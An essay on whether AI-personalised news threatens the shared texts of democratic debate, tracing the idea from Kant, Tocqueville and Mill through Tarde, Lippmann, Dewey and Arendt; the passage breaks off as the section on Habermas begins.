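# Common texts or personalised information: can a shared public conversation survive?

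## What a common text is and what personalisation changes

A common text is a work, such as an article, broadcast, book or speech, that many members of a society have encountered in the same form and can refer to. Political thinkers disagree about whether a democracy needs such works. Some say it does, because people cannot argue together without something in common to argue about. Others reply that people should choose their own reading, that the works everybody knew were usually those of the powerful, and that varied reading makes a society wiser. Personalisation, which means fitting information to one person, can make common texts rarer, and software that writes a new text for each reader can inform people without them.

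Suppose a town council proposes to close the swimming pool. Two neighbours read the same local paper, which has the story on its front page, with the council's estimate of the repair bill and an angry quotation from the swimming club. When they meet, one can say "two million, for a boiler?" and the other knows she means the council's estimate. Two other neighbours have each asked an app for a summary of the day's news. One of them swims, and her summary opens with the pool. His opens with football and mentions the pool in half a sentence about council savings, with no figure. They can still talk about it, but she has to tell him the story first, and he then argues with her account of a summary he has never seen.

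Some people already get their news as the second pair of neighbours do. In December 2025 the Washington Post launched a podcast that differs from listener to listener. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the software picks roughly four top stories to suit each person's reading and listening history, and two synthetic hosts discuss them. NHPR's *Is The Washington Post's new AI podcast a hallmark of the future?* (2025) explains that a language model turns a Post article into a short script, and a second model checks the script for accuracy. Two subscribers may therefore hear reporting from the same article in different words. Getting news from AI is still uncommon. In the global survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people said they used chatbots for news each week, and 1%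 called them their main source.

### The public sphere and the duty to give reasons

The neighbours' conversation at the gate belongs to what theorists call the public sphere, the arenas outside the state where people discuss matters of common concern and form public opinion. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas published the best-known theory of it in 1962. Spiekermann gives a more recent and much simpler account in *Why Populists Do Well on Social Media*, which models the public sphere as a room. Anyone may come in, speak, or leave. Each person chooses whom to listen to, but someone who stays in the room may have to hear an unwelcome speaker until there is a suitable moment to turn away. Everyone can also see who is talking to whom.

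Deliberative democracy is the view that laws are legitimate when people can justify them in free public reasoning among equals. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they would impose. They do not require debate about everything, and allow bargaining between groups, and even secret operations, if someone can justify using those methods. The philosopher Cristina Lafont describes the ideal as a procedure in which political decisions rest on public deliberation among citizens. On either account, a vote of councillors is not quite enough to close the pool, because residents should be able to hear the reasons and answer them.

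The definition does not settle whether they must also have read the same article, and people who accept the ideal disagree about it. Dommett and Verovšek (2021), in *Promoting Democracy in the Digital Public Sphere*, use two benchmarks for good debate, which are common, public sources of information and participants from different walks of life. Lycarião (2024), in *Disentangling Public Sphere Fragmentation From Media Choice Expansion*, requires only that the media supply society with a shared agenda, which citizens may get to through whatever outlets they like.

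### Four things people can share

Much of the disagreement is about what people need to have in common, which could be at least four things: a text, a set of facts, an agenda, or an arena in which people answer one another. People share an agenda when they agree on which issues are worth discussing, whether or not they read the same works about them. Moeller and colleagues, in *Shrinking core* (2016), describe it as a set of topics that structure public debate, and Magin and colleagues, in *Common Core in Danger* (2021), treat the media's ability to create this common core of issues as pivotal to the public sphere. The four are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together in a town with one newspaper, but each can exist without the others.

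People can read the same text without agreeing on what is true or important, and without ever talking to each other. For example, two residents may read the same front page about the closure of the town pool. One believes the repair estimate, and the other thinks the council invented it. One considers the closure the issue of the year, while the other turns the page to look for news of the bypass. They live at opposite ends of town and never speak.

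A fact can spread without a common text. Everyone in a town may know that the pool closes in March, one person from a notice on the door and another from a cousin who works there, without anyone thinking it worth arguing about.

People can also share an agenda without sharing facts or knowing each other. Two residents may both put the pool at the top of their list of local problems, though one has the repair bill from the council's newsletter and the other has a figure a tenth the size from a campaign group, and they may never meet. Choi (2025) studies people in this position in *From Personalized News Curation to Shared Issue Concerns in Fragmentation Era*. Choi treats two people as linked when they follow the same set of issues more often than other pairs do, even if they have no contact. In Choi's view, the link matters because strangers who attend to the same issues later vote with those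 issues in mind.

People can share an arena without having read the same things. At an open-microphone evening in the town hall, one resident might speak about the pool, the next about dog mess and a third about a war abroad. They have read nothing in common, dispute each other's facts and have no agreed list of topics, yet anyone in the hall can answer anyone else. Spiekermann's room is similar, since none of its rules requires the people inside to have read anything beforehand.

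An arena can still produce common texts. If one speaker addresses the whole hall for ten minutes, everyone leaves having heard the same speech. If the hall is large enough, or the speech is televised, it becomes a common text for the society. It may also create common knowledge, which Spiekermann counts among the main functions of a public sphere. A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact. It has common knowledge only if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. A public announcement is the easiest way to create common knowledge, because the listeners can see one another listening. Spiekermann is most interested in common knowledge that one's opponents disagree in good faith, which people can gain together by watching a real argument that ends with both sides unconvinced.

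### The same copy, or the same kind of thing

Common knowledge explains why it matters whether two people have encountered the same work or only the same type of work. *Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which software generates everything a woman called Maya reads and watches. At lunch, a colleague mentions a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. Maya has also seen one, narrated by someone who sounded like her favourite voice actor. She does not ask whether it was the same film, and there would be little point, since hers was made for her.

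Suppose both films happened to give the same account of why the climbers died. Maya and her colleague would have mutual knowledge, because each would know the account, but they would not have common knowledge, because neither could assume that the other knew it. If there were only one film, Maya could infer what her colleague had seen from what she had seen herself, and they could settle a disagreement about what the narrator said by replaying the scene. A broadcast that everyone watches at the same hour adds a little more, because each viewer knows that the others are watching.

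Versions of a text can be more or less the same. Newspapers print regional editions, and novels reach most of their readers in translation. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed a journalist who had used Taylor Swift to present research on music and recovery from surgery to younger listeners, and Metallica to present it to older ones. A grandmother and grandson who heard those two pieces would share the finding but not quite the text, and his remark about the Taylor Swift part would puzzle her. A workable test is whether, when one person refers to something in the work, the other has met it too. Two translations of a novel mostly pass this test, but two summaries generated from one article often will not.

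### Three kinds of personalisation

The news can be personalised in three ways, which differ in how they can reduce what readers have in common. Readers can choose their own outlets, which Choi calls manual filtering. Software can choose among existing items, as a recommender system does when it selects and ranks articles or videos for each user. Software can also write a new text.

Readers' own choices can remove the common text, since nobody has to buy the local paper. They can also remove shared facts and the shared agenda, if readers go only to outlets that never mention the pool. They affect the arena only when readers stay away from it, which Spiekermann's model protects as part of the freedom to associate. Whatever a reader skips still exists in the form that others saw, so a neighbour can pass it on. Readers may also make the same choices. Choi combined records of people's online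 news use with survey answers around a presidential election in South Korea, and found that filtering by hand, where it led people to more kinds of news, made them more likely to share issues with others. An election makes such a result more likely, because politics then reaches people who ordinarily avoid it, but the finding still shows that choosing for oneself need not shrink the shared agenda.

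A recommender system can remove the same three things, and its users are less likely to notice. A man who skips the local paper knows he skipped it, but he may not know that his feed left out the pool. On a social platform, the system also affects the arena, because it ranks the posts and replies. Spiekermann gives the example of Twitter users who follow the same political debate but see different tweets from it, so they cannot witness one another taking part. The items themselves are still the same for everyone, so one user can send another a link and both will have read the same thing. A recommender may even show one video to half the country, if its designers give enough weight to popularity.

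With generated text, the work itself varies between readers. Yu and colleagues observe that research on personalised news had generally assumed a stable article, which a system delivered to some people and withheld from others, whereas a single report can now take different lengths, languages, formats and emphases. Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute calls such material "liquid content". *Claude's ability to remix 'liquid content' is 'serious challenge for news media'* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a talk in which he recounted asking the chatbot Claude about heatwaves in Britain and receiving questions and answers, weather warnings, and graphs that he could filter by region. If each reader's version is different enough, two loyal readers of one newspaper can open the same story on the same morning and have no common text, which cannot happen with the other two kinds of personalisation.

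What happens to the other three shared things depends on how people use the software. A newspaper could give every subscriber the same four stories in different words and leave the agenda intact. Shared facts survive if every version is accurate and keeps the essential facts. The Washington Post's versions often fell short. Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’* that more than two-thirds of the podcast scripts failed to meet the paper's standards in internal tests. The arena is at risk only if software also rewrites what people say to each other, as it does in Sarkar's story. Assistants there redraft every email once for the sender and again for Maya, so she answers a version of her colleague's message that her colleague never wrote.

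Generated text can also bring people into a shared conversation. In the Reuters Institute's survey, a third of those asked why they use chatbots for news mentioned translation into their preferred language. The front page about the pool was never a common text for a resident who reads little English, but a translated summary may bring her to the town hall.

### Fragmentation and polarisation

Fragmentation and polarisation are different problems, though people often use the words as if they meant the same thing. Fragmentation is a fall in either audience overlap (the extent to which the same people use the same outlets or read the same items) or the shared agenda. Polarisation is growing distance or hostility between political camps. Either can occur without the other. Two camps that detest each other may still watch the same televised debate and fight over the same issues, while a population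 can divide into followers of cricket, gardening or planning law who bear one another no ill will.

Lycarião makes this point against much of the research. Political factions may disagree intensely and still engage with a common agenda, so evidence of hostility, or of partisans who read only their own side, does not establish fragmentation. Nor does a growing number of outlets, which may simply reflect a more varied society. Lycarião uses the word more strictly than the definition above, and would not count a fall in audience overlap by itself as fragmentation. The stricter test is whether the same issues become prominent among the public, in the media and in political institutions. The wider definition has the advantage of leaving open whether a society can lose its common texts without harm.

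Lycarião argues that the harm depends on where agreement about which issues matter breaks down. If only committed partisans keep separate lists of issues, the damage is mild, because the less political majority may still converge on a few. It is worse if the public, the media and politicians attend to different things, since politicians then misread what people want. The most dangerous case is one in which hardly any issue reaches enough people to matter. Lycarião borrows a threshold for this, which is that a tenth of the population names the issue among the most important. Politicians who see that only their own supporters are watching will answer only to them. Fragmentation might feed polarisation in this way, but that causal claim needs testing, because it does not follow from the definitions.

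### Two questions of value

What a society loses if its common texts disappear depends on which of the four shared things makes them valuable. If common texts matter only because they spread facts and set an agenda, a town loses very little when every personalised summary mentions the pool and gives the right figure. If the text itself matters, because people can check it or count on others having read it, the town loses something even when every summary is accurate. Having seen the same thing may also be valuable in itself, as with what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls solidarity goods, which are worth more to each person the more people enjoy them. The loss is not only political. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) raises concerns about "communal texts", the books and stories that book clubs and fan communities gather around, and about stories fitted so closely to one reader that nobody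 else cares about them.

The other question is what anyone may do to keep common texts at the expense of choice. A state might fund a public broadcaster or require platforms to show certain items to everyone, and either would raise the question of who picks the items. Spiekermann wants people to meet views they did not choose, but also thinks that a society which forced its members to be constantly present in the public sphere would be totalitarian in that respect. Sarkar fears a world of wholly private media but warns against mandating sameness, because people can bring something distinctive to a conversation only if they have had experiences that others have not. So a person's view of how serious the loss of common texts is does not settle whether they will accept public funding or compulsion.

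## 1784 to 1901: The newspaper as common reading, and Mill's objection

Both sides of the dispute over common texts are older than broadcasting. By 1840 Alexis de Tocqueville had explained why a democratic people could not act together without newspapers, and in 1859 John Stuart Mill complained that the English had begun to read the same things and were becoming alike. Tocqueville wanted to know how Americans got anything done, and Mill was worried about character. Because neither was writing about common texts as such, their arguments need some reconstruction before they can be set against each other. So does an earlier argument by Immanuel Kant, from which much later talk of a reading public descends.

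### Kant and readers one has never met

In December 1783 a Berlin pastor, Johann Friedrich Zöllner, published an article against civil marriage in a monthly journal, the *Berlinische Monatsschrift*. In a footnote he complained that nobody had ever told him what enlightenment was. A year later the journal printed Kant's reply, *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). Kant calls enlightenment a person's way out of immaturity, which he defines as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. Few people manage this alone, he thinks, but a public is more likely to if its members are free to make public use of their reason.

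Kant uses "private" and "public" differently from modern usage. People use reason privately when they exercise it in an official post, under instructions. A clergyman preaching to his congregation is therefore using it privately, however many people are in the church, because he speaks for an institution that tells him what to teach. He uses reason publicly when he publishes his doubts about the creed, because he then writes as a scholar "before the entire literate world". Anyone can take up that role, whatever their job. An officer must carry out an order and a citizen must pay his taxes, but either may afterwards publish a criticism for readers to judge.

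Kant never explains why this should need writing, but the reason is easy to supply. A sermon reaches people who already belong to the preacher's church and defer to him, and he can appeal to what they all accept. An author has no authority over a reader in another town and another church, so he can persuade that reader only with reasons. The reader also needs the author's actual words. If one critic attacks a sermon as his cousin remembered it and another attacks it from a rumour, they are not yet judging the same thing. In 1784 only print could put identical words in front of people who would never meet.

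Kant asks only that everybody be able to read a text, not that everybody has read it. In a note to his own essay, he wrote that he had just seen an announcement of an answer to the same question by the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, that the issue containing it had not yet reached him in Königsberg, and that he would otherwise have held his own piece back. He had missed the text that mattered most to his argument, but the exchange still worked because subscribers could compare the two answers.

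Kant's literate world was small. *Authority, Publicity, and the Spirit of Freedom* cites a classic essay by Laursen that ties Kant's idea of a public to reading societies, the stage and published exchanges of letters, none of which reached most Prussians. Kant also expected little action from this public, and approved of a ruler who lets his subjects argue as they like so long as they obey. He imagined that insight might one day spread far enough for people to bring the crown a joint proposal for change, but he said little about how they would find out that they agreed.

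### Tocqueville on scattered people

That question is central to the second volume of Tocqueville's *Democracy in America* (1840). In an aristocracy, he argues, joint action is easy to start because the great families can see one another from a distance and each brings its dependants along. In a democracy people are roughly equal, and each is weak. They are also prone to what he calls individualism, a calm inclination to withdraw among family and friends and leave society to look after itself. Anything large must be done by associations, which have to bring together people who do not yet know that the others exist.

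His best example is temperance. When he first heard that a hundred thousand Americans had publicly promised not to drink spirits, he took it for a joke, and wondered why they could not drink water quietly at home. He later understood that they wanted to make sobriety respectable, which drinking water at home would never have done. He thought a Frenchman with the same worry would have written to the government about the taverns.

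Suppose a thousand people in a state are each alarmed by drunkenness. There is no point in one of them paying a subscription or giving up an evening unless others will too. Their work and small incomes keep them at home, and each may well suppose that nobody else minds. Then an editor prints their private complaint, and they learn how many others share it, where to write and when to meet. After the meeting they still need the paper to keep the association alive, because they cannot see one another daily. Tocqueville has this role in mind when he writes, in the chapter on newspapers in *Democracy in America*, that "nothing but a newspaper can drop the same thought into a thousand minds" at one moment.

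It matters to Tocqueville's argument that the thought arrives in public. A thousand private letters would make nobody readier to act, because no recipient would know that the others had received one. A newspaper goes some way towards creating that common knowledge. Tocqueville lacked the term but saw the effect, remarking that a newspaper speaks to each reader in the name of all the others. The would-be members of an association need to share a purpose, a place and a date, and to have some assurance that the others know them too. Differently worded notices would serve just as well if every recipient could count on the rest having received one. No such notices existed in 1840, and the newspaper supplied both the details and the assurance.

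Tocqueville's argument supports many common texts, each with a few thousand readers, rather than one paper that the whole country reads. He thought that newspapers and associations produced each other, and he attributed the large number of American papers to the many Americans who helped run a township or county and needed news of it. He reasoned that an editor stays in business only by printing what a fair number of people already half think, so every surviving paper is evidence of at least the beginnings of an association among its readers. The evidence is weaker than the reasoning, because although America did have many newspapers and associations, it also had widespread literacy and cheap newspaper postage, which would have multiplied both whether or not either produced the other.

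He admitted that newspapers often led citizens into badly thought-out schemes together, but judged this a smaller evil than having no common activity at all. He also worried that newspapers press scattered people to agree as well as helping them act together, which is a more serious problem for anyone who cites him in defence of common reading. The more equal people are, the harder each finds it to hold an opinion that the multitude rejects, and a paper that speaks in the name of all its other readers gains power as the individual reader grows weaker.

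### Mill on reading the same things

Mill had reviewed both volumes of *Democracy in America*, and he took up this worry in *On Liberty* (1859). In the third chapter he says that most people no longer get their opinions from the Church, the state or books. They get them from newspapers, where "men much like themselves, addressing them or speaking in their name", do their thinking for them on the spur of the moment. Near the end of the chapter he adds that people of different ranks, trades and neighbourhoods used to live in something like different worlds, but now, comparatively speaking, they read, hear and see the same things, go to the same places, and have the same hopes and fears.

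Reading is only one item in that list. Mill also blames political reform, schooling, better communications and commerce, and above all the rise of public opinion, which leaves no powerful group with an interest in protecting dissenters. He favours most of these changes, but complains that together they remove something people need in order to develop.

Mill argues that a person's powers of judgement, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who does a thing because others do it makes no choice and so gets no exercise. This is an argument for freedom, but Mill also borrows from the German writer Wilhelm von Humboldt the view that people need a variety of situations as well as freedom. If everyone has the same schooling and reads the same newspaper, they will tend to choose alike even when the law leaves them entirely free, because they have not been shown other possibilities. Common reading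 therefore troubles him even where nobody enforces it. Defenders of personalised media relied on the same idea from the 1990s onwards.

Mill argues that nobody knows in advance which ways of living are good, so people have to try different ones, and others can then compare the results. Few people start anything new, and those few need surroundings that do not wear them down. The rest benefit because they can recognise a good example and knowingly follow it. Where everyone is alike, there is nothing to compare. Mill extends this argument from individuals to societies, using history as evidence. He holds that Europe advanced because its classes and nations were very different and repeatedly failed to suppress one another, while China, where custom and education had made people alike, had stood still for thousands of years.

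Mill's comparison of Europe with China is weak as history. Victorians commonly assumed that China did not change, but when Mill published, the Taiping rebels, whose own creed drew on Christianity, had been fighting the Chinese empire for eight years. Europe also differed from China in too many ways for variety alone to explain their different histories. Mill's philosophical argument does not depend on the comparison, but it has a gap. He moves quickly from people reading the same things to people becoming the same, yet readers of the same article can draw opposite conclusions from it. He needs the further claim that common reading limits which conclusions occur to anyone. He comes close to it in the last lines of the chapter, where he says that people soon become unable to conceive of diversity when they have not seen it for a while.

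### Whether Mill's two chapters fit together

The second chapter of the same book defends free discussion, and it seems to want people to have a lot in common. Mill argues that a suppressed opinion may be true, and only someone who thinks himself infallible could rule that out. If it is false, people who hold the true opinion still need it, because without an opponent they forget their reasons and keep the belief as a dead formula. Most often each side has part of the truth and needs the other for the rest. Mill writes that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", so people must hear the rival view from those who believe it and defend it as well as they can, not just from their own teachers.

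The chapters support each other up to a point. Opinions can collide only if they differ, and people who all live in the same circumstances will run out of different opinions. Mill saw the danger in the second chapter too. He writes that as knowledge advances, serious controversy will end on one question after another. He regards this as necessary but also as a loss, and he would like teachers to invent a substitute that confronts pupils with the difficulties as sharply as a real opponent would.

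But opinions can collide only if the people who hold them also come into contact. A squire and a weaver who lived in different worlds and read different things may have held very different opinions, but neither had to defend them to the other. The railways, schools and newspapers that Mill blames for making people alike also brought the weaver's argument within the squire's reach. Mill does not say this, though an observation in his second chapter could have led him to it. He writes that when a man trusts "the world", he means the part of it he comes into contact with, such as his party, sect, church or class. A country of separate worlds produces people who think this way.

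Mill's second and third chapters can be reconciled, because a collision of opinions requires people to share only a little. Two camps that disagree about the tax on imported corn need a common question, and each needs the other's case in the other's own words. If they trade pamphlets, both camps know the same two works, which become common texts in a small way, but the readers' opinions are no more alike than before. They need not take the same daily paper, and not everyone needs to read the pamphlets. Mill concedes that free discussion often makes partisans worse, and says that the benefit goes to calmer bystanders who listen to both sides. His second chapter therefore supports some overlap in what people read, at least among those bystanders, while his third opposes a general sameness.

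Mill does not explain why a contented reader would ever pick up the other side's pamphlet. He comes closest in the last chapter, where he discusses education. He wants the law to make parents educate their children, but he calls a general education run by the state a device for making people exactly alike. Schools should differ, and public examinations should check the results. On religion and politics, examiners should ask only about facts, such as which authors hold an opinion and on what grounds. That would give every child some acquaintance with rival views without requiring any particular book, but he proposes nothing similar for adults.

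### Tarde on newspapers and conversation

Tocqueville and Mill both describe a reader alone with a newspaper. Gabriel Tarde, a former magistrate who became a professor at the Collège de France, was more interested in what happened after the reader put it down. His *L'opinion et la foule* (1901) includes an essay on crowds and publics and another on opinion and conversation. He describes a public as people who sit in their separate homes with the same newspaper, joined by each one's awareness that many others hold the same idea at the same moment. A crowd has to gather in one place, so it can grow no larger than a voice will carry.

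As proof, Tarde describes a man who reads a newspaper eagerly until he notices that it is a month old, or only yesterday's, and loses interest. The facts are as interesting as before, so he must have lost the belief that others are reading them with him. One might object that old news is simply less useful. Tarde gives a good answer, though not a proof, which is that topical does not mean recent. Napoleon had been topical in France for some years, long after his death, while remarkable events in Africa and Asia seemed not at all topical during the Dreyfus affair, the quarrel over a Jewish officer convicted of treason. This awareness of simultaneous readers, which Benedict Anderson compared in 1983 to a ceremony, needed trains and the telegraph as well as the press. During the Revolution, Paris papers reached the south two or three times a week and eight days late, and Tarde thinks reading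 them was then not very different from reading a book.

The essay on conversation describes how reading becomes a political force. Antunes reduces this process to a sequence of news, conversation, opinion and action.

Tarde says every paper has a main attraction that draws the attention of all its readers, however varied the other pages are, so each morning the press gives its public the day's subject of conversation. The subject changes from week to week, but at any moment people far apart are talking about the same thing. Tarde counts this growing similarity between conversations among the chief features of his age.

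People then have conversations, which Tarde, as quoted in Michon's *Arythmie et médias* (2010), defines as dialogue without direct and immediate use, in which people speak mostly for pleasure or politeness. Such talk influences them in ways no article can, through tone of voice and glances as much as through argument. Tarde writes that without it, newspapers would have no deep or lasting effect, like a vibrating string with no sounding board.

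Tarde argues that people adjust their judgements to one another when they talk, and that this produces opinion. He defines opinion as a temporary and more or less logical cluster of judgements on current questions, reproduced in many people of the same country and time. Each of them must be at least dimly aware that the others judge alike. If everyone thought himself alone in his view, there would be no opinion, even if all the views matched.

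Finally, opinion acts on those in power. Ministers give way to it, and for Tarde power is really made in the cafés, salons and shops where people chat. Prices depend on opinion too. Michon points to Tarde's claim that without conversation there would be no opinion, and without opinion no economic value.

The press mainly contributes a shared agenda to this sequence. Two neighbours who take rival papers can argue about Dreyfus all evening, provided both papers lead with him. Tarde's two essays seem to disagree about whether newspapers encourage conversation, and he had no measurements, which might have settled the point. In the essay on conversation, he says that newspapers stimulate talk. In the one on publics, he says that press polemics spare France a great many quarrels in cafés, and that lecture halls are emptying because people prefer to read the speech in the paper. Both could be true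 if the press reduced audiences but gave those who still chatted more to chat about, but he does not connect the two claims.

Tarde also noticed that readers and newspapers choose each other. A reader tries several papers until he finds one that flatters his prejudices, while the editor watches subscriptions and cancellations and adjusts the paper's line to suit. This produces a uniform group that a skilled journalist can lead almost anywhere. Tarde knew parts of France where antisemitism flourished although nobody there had ever seen a Jew, because people read the antisemitic papers. He thought the danger of the new age was the man who read only one newspaper, and added that this was nearly everyone.

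He was still fairly hopeful, because a person can belong to several publics at once but to only one crowd, and because rival newspapers counteract one another. In his view, overlapping publics agree on enough to form a single Opinion, most visibly in wartime. But he thought new ideas came from individuals rather than from this Opinion. To think, he says, a person must withdraw from the public as well as from the crowd, which newspapers were making harder every year.

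## 1922 to 1962: Theories of the public in the age of mass media

Tarde thought that newspapers gave people subjects to talk about and that conversation turned those subjects into opinion. The First World War made newspapers harder to trust. The British government and press worked together to keep up support for the war, and The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* describes some of the lies they spread, including one about German "corpse factories". Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had written propaganda leaflets for the US Army in France, concluded that citizens could not learn enough from the news to govern themselves, however many of them read it. The philosopher John Dewey replied to him, and the German-born thinkers Hannah Arendt and Jürgen Habermas took up related questions after the next war, when radio and television were giving whole countries the same programmes.

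### Lippmann on pictures and news

Lippmann (1922) opens *Public Opinion* with an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. It had no telegraph cable, and a mail steamer called once every sixty days. In mid-September the islanders went to the quay to ask the captain about the verdict in a Paris murder trial, which they had read was approaching in their latest newspaper. He told them that Britain and France had been at war with Germany for more than six weeks. The islanders had behaved as friends throughout that time, although they were officially enemies.

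The islanders had most of what defenders of common reading ask for: they read the same newspaper, agreed on the topic of the day, and could discuss it face to face. Yet they believed their countries were at peace when they were at war. Lippmann argues from this that people respond to the pictures of the world in their heads, and that a picture can be false even if everybody shares it. He thought that other Europeans had been similarly mistaken that summer, though for days or hours instead of weeks, and had gone on making goods they would never be able to ship.

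A faster steamer would have brought Lippmann's islanders the news in time, but he thinks delay is the least of the obstacles to understanding public affairs. Governments keep secrets, and most people spend only a few minutes a day on newspapers. A reporter has to fit a complicated event into a few hundred words, which readers then interpret through stereotypes. Lippmann borrowed that word from printing to describe people's ready-made ideas of what a striker, a banker or a foreigner is like.

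In 1920 Lippmann and a fellow journalist, Charles Merz, examined the New York Times's reports on the Russian Revolution and found that within two years the paper had reported 91 times that the Bolshevik regime had fallen or was about to fall. Lippmann did not think dishonesty was the main cause. In his view, news signals that something has happened, and it is reliable where somebody keeps a good record, as with share prices and election results. Where nobody does, journalists have little to go on except other people's opinions. Every resident of the town with the swimming pool might read the council's estimate on the same front page and repeat it accurately without knowing whether two million is a fair price for the repair.

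In 1922 Lippmann proposed independent bodies of experts to establish the facts, chiefly for decision-makers. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he expected even less of ordinary citizens. He wrote that he had never met anybody, from a president to a professor of political science, who came near the ideal of a citizen competent to judge everything. He thought better schooling would not produce such people, because new problems arise faster than teachers can cover them. He described the public in any dispute as its spectators, who will be the actors in some other dispute. Spectators cannot judge the merits, but they can back one side when the people directly involved fail to settle the matter. They should choose that side by outward signs, such as whether it will submit its case to inquiry and keep to agreed rules. On this view, a resident should not try to work out what a boiler costs, but she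 should notice if the council refuses to let anyone check its figure.

This theory requires citizens to share very little. They have to notice the same crisis at roughly the same time and learn who has refused an inquiry, but they can get this information from any source, in any words. Somebody must still report the refusal accurately, and for this Lippmann relies on the press, whose failures he had just described at book length.

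### Dewey on how a public forms

Dewey wrote *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) largely in response to Lippmann, and he accepted much of his diagnosis. The two men did not debate in the usual sense, and scholars from the 1980s onwards did most to cast them as opponents. In the chapter "Search for the Great Community", Dewey agrees that the "omni-competent" individual is an illusion. He thinks earlier theorists had generalised from two unusual groups: shrewd businessmen who ran their firms by careful accounting, and citizens of small, settled places who knew everybody a proposal would affect.

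Dewey disagrees with Lippmann about what follows from the limits of individual citizens' knowledge. He blames the illusion of the all-competent citizen on a mistaken theory of knowledge, according to which each mind learns by its own contact with things. Dewey argues that knowledge depends on association and communication. An engineer, for example, uses methods and instruments that other people developed and taught her, and would know very little without them. If he is right, Lippmann has shown that citizens are incompetent when tested one at a time, but not what they could understand together.

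Dewey defines a public by the consequences of people's dealings. If a deal affects only the people who make it, it is private. If it affects others seriously enough that they need some say in it, those others form a public. Suppose a mill empties its dye into a river. The anglers and laundries downstream have a common interest, but they cannot act on it together while each of them blames the weather for the discoloured water. Dewey holds that people can say "we" in the full sense only when they perceive the results of acting together and want to achieve or prevent them. He thinks this requires signs, because human activities affect one another whether or not anybody notices. Once people have words and records for what is happening, they can compare cases, foresee results and turn separate wants into a shared purpose.

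By the 1920s, industry had spread such consequences across continents. A farmer might lose his living because of a harvest or a bank failure in a country he had never visited. Dewey used the name Great Society for this mass of people, who affected one another without understanding how, and asked what would turn it into a Great Community. He insisted that there is "no public without full publicity" about the consequences that concern it, which requires freedom to investigate as well as to publish. Repealing the censorship laws had not been enough, because publishers filled the available space with advertising, propaganda and sensations, meaning passing incidents cut off from their causes. Specialists also had to explain what they knew in terms other people could understand.

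In the last chapter of the book, Dewey adds the condition that matters most to the dispute about common texts. Print only partly informs people until they have talked over what they read, and he thinks they do this best in local communities. "Vision is a spectator; hearing is a participator", he writes. Tocqueville's newspaper gives a thousand readers the same thought and tells them where to meet. For Dewey, the thought becomes fully theirs only when they meet and discuss it. He would probably not mind if the anglers and the launderers had learned about the dye from different papers, provided that they understood one another's reports.

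Dewey also distrusts rule by experts. A shoemaker may know best how to mend a shoe, he says, but the wearer knows that it pinches and where. Experts who lose touch with the public, he argues, become a class with private interests. This argument works well against leaving decisions to experts, but less well against Lippmann's more modest suggestion that experts should supply the facts.

The weakness of Dewey's reply is that it is conditional. He says he will not explain how the conditions might come about or predict that they will, and he admits that the kind of knowledge a democratic public needs does not yet exist. His two requirements are also in tension. Neighbours may discuss the colour of their river for years without suspecting a mill fifty miles upstream, because they can learn about it only from an outside report. Dewey knew this and wanted local talk to be open to news from everywhere,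 but he gives no reason to think that neighbours will prefer reports about mills to the sensational news he complains about.

### Arendt's table

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) uses "public" to mean both whatever everybody can see and hear and the world that people have in common. By "the world" she means the things people have made and the affairs that go on among those who live with them, rather than nature. This world lies between people as a table lies between those who sit round it, and it "relates and separates men at the same time". She compares mass society to a séance at which the table suddenly vanishes, so that two people sitting opposite each other are no longer separated but no longer have anything to do with each other either.

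Arendt contrasts the table with bonds that join people directly, such as family feeling or the charity that early Christians hoped would unite believers. People joined this way need no world between them, and she remarks, following Augustine, that even robbers may have such a bond. People at a table need not love one another or agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* notes that she did not think of politics as a way to unite individuals around a shared idea of the good.

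Arendt argues that being seen and heard by others matters because everyone sees and hears from a different position. She thinks that reality can appear reliably only when many people can look at one thing from many sides while knowing that it is one thing. Suppose that a swimmer, a taxpayer, a former lifeguard and a man whose garden backs on to the local swimming pool all describe the pool at a public meeting. Where their accounts fit together, each can conclude that the pool really is like that. Where they clash, each learns that something they had taken for a fact about the pool may be a result of their own position. If the others had merely repeated the swimmer's account, their agreement would have been no better evidence than her account alone.

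Arendt therefore thinks identical views destroy the common world as surely as isolation does. Under a tyranny, people may become so cut off that nobody can agree with anybody else. In a mass society or in mass hysteria, everybody behaves like a member of one family, only extending their neighbour's perspective. Arendt regards both groups as imprisoned in a single experience, because nobody gains a second point of view when a million people share the same one. She writes that the common world ends when people see it under only one aspect.

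Arendt therefore separates sharing an object from becoming alike, which Mill had run together when he complained that people were becoming the same by reading the same things. She wants people to attend to the same thing and remain different. Her argument does not lead straight to a defence of common texts, because the object her citizens share is the pool, and a front page about the pool shows it only from the reporter's position. If a town's residents know the pool only from its one paper, they may have a common text and still be close to losing their common world. Two rival papers would serve them better, unless the reports differed so much that readers could not tell they were about the same pool. Arendt describes almost the same limit when she fears the moment when people can no longer recognise "the sameness of the object", but she gives no way of telling how near a society is to it.

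She also says that a common world must last longer than the people in it. A town hall, a constitution or a novel that grandparents have read meets this condition much better than a daily newspaper does.

Her case has other difficulties. She takes her model of public life from the Greek city, where citizens had time to debate because women and slaves did the work at home, as she explains. She also asserts the conformity of her own time without measuring it, and a visitor to the United States in 1958 might have found plenty of disagreement. Neither objection refutes her argument that people who all look from the same position cannot correct one another, however many or few modern societies are like that.

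### Habermas's coffee houses

Habermas looked for his model in eighteenth-century Europe instead of Athens. His 1962 book was published in English as *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1989). He died on 14 March 2026, aged 96. Prospect's *Obituary* (2026) traces his life's work to his discovery, as a teenager during the Nuremberg trials, that he had grown up under a criminal regime.

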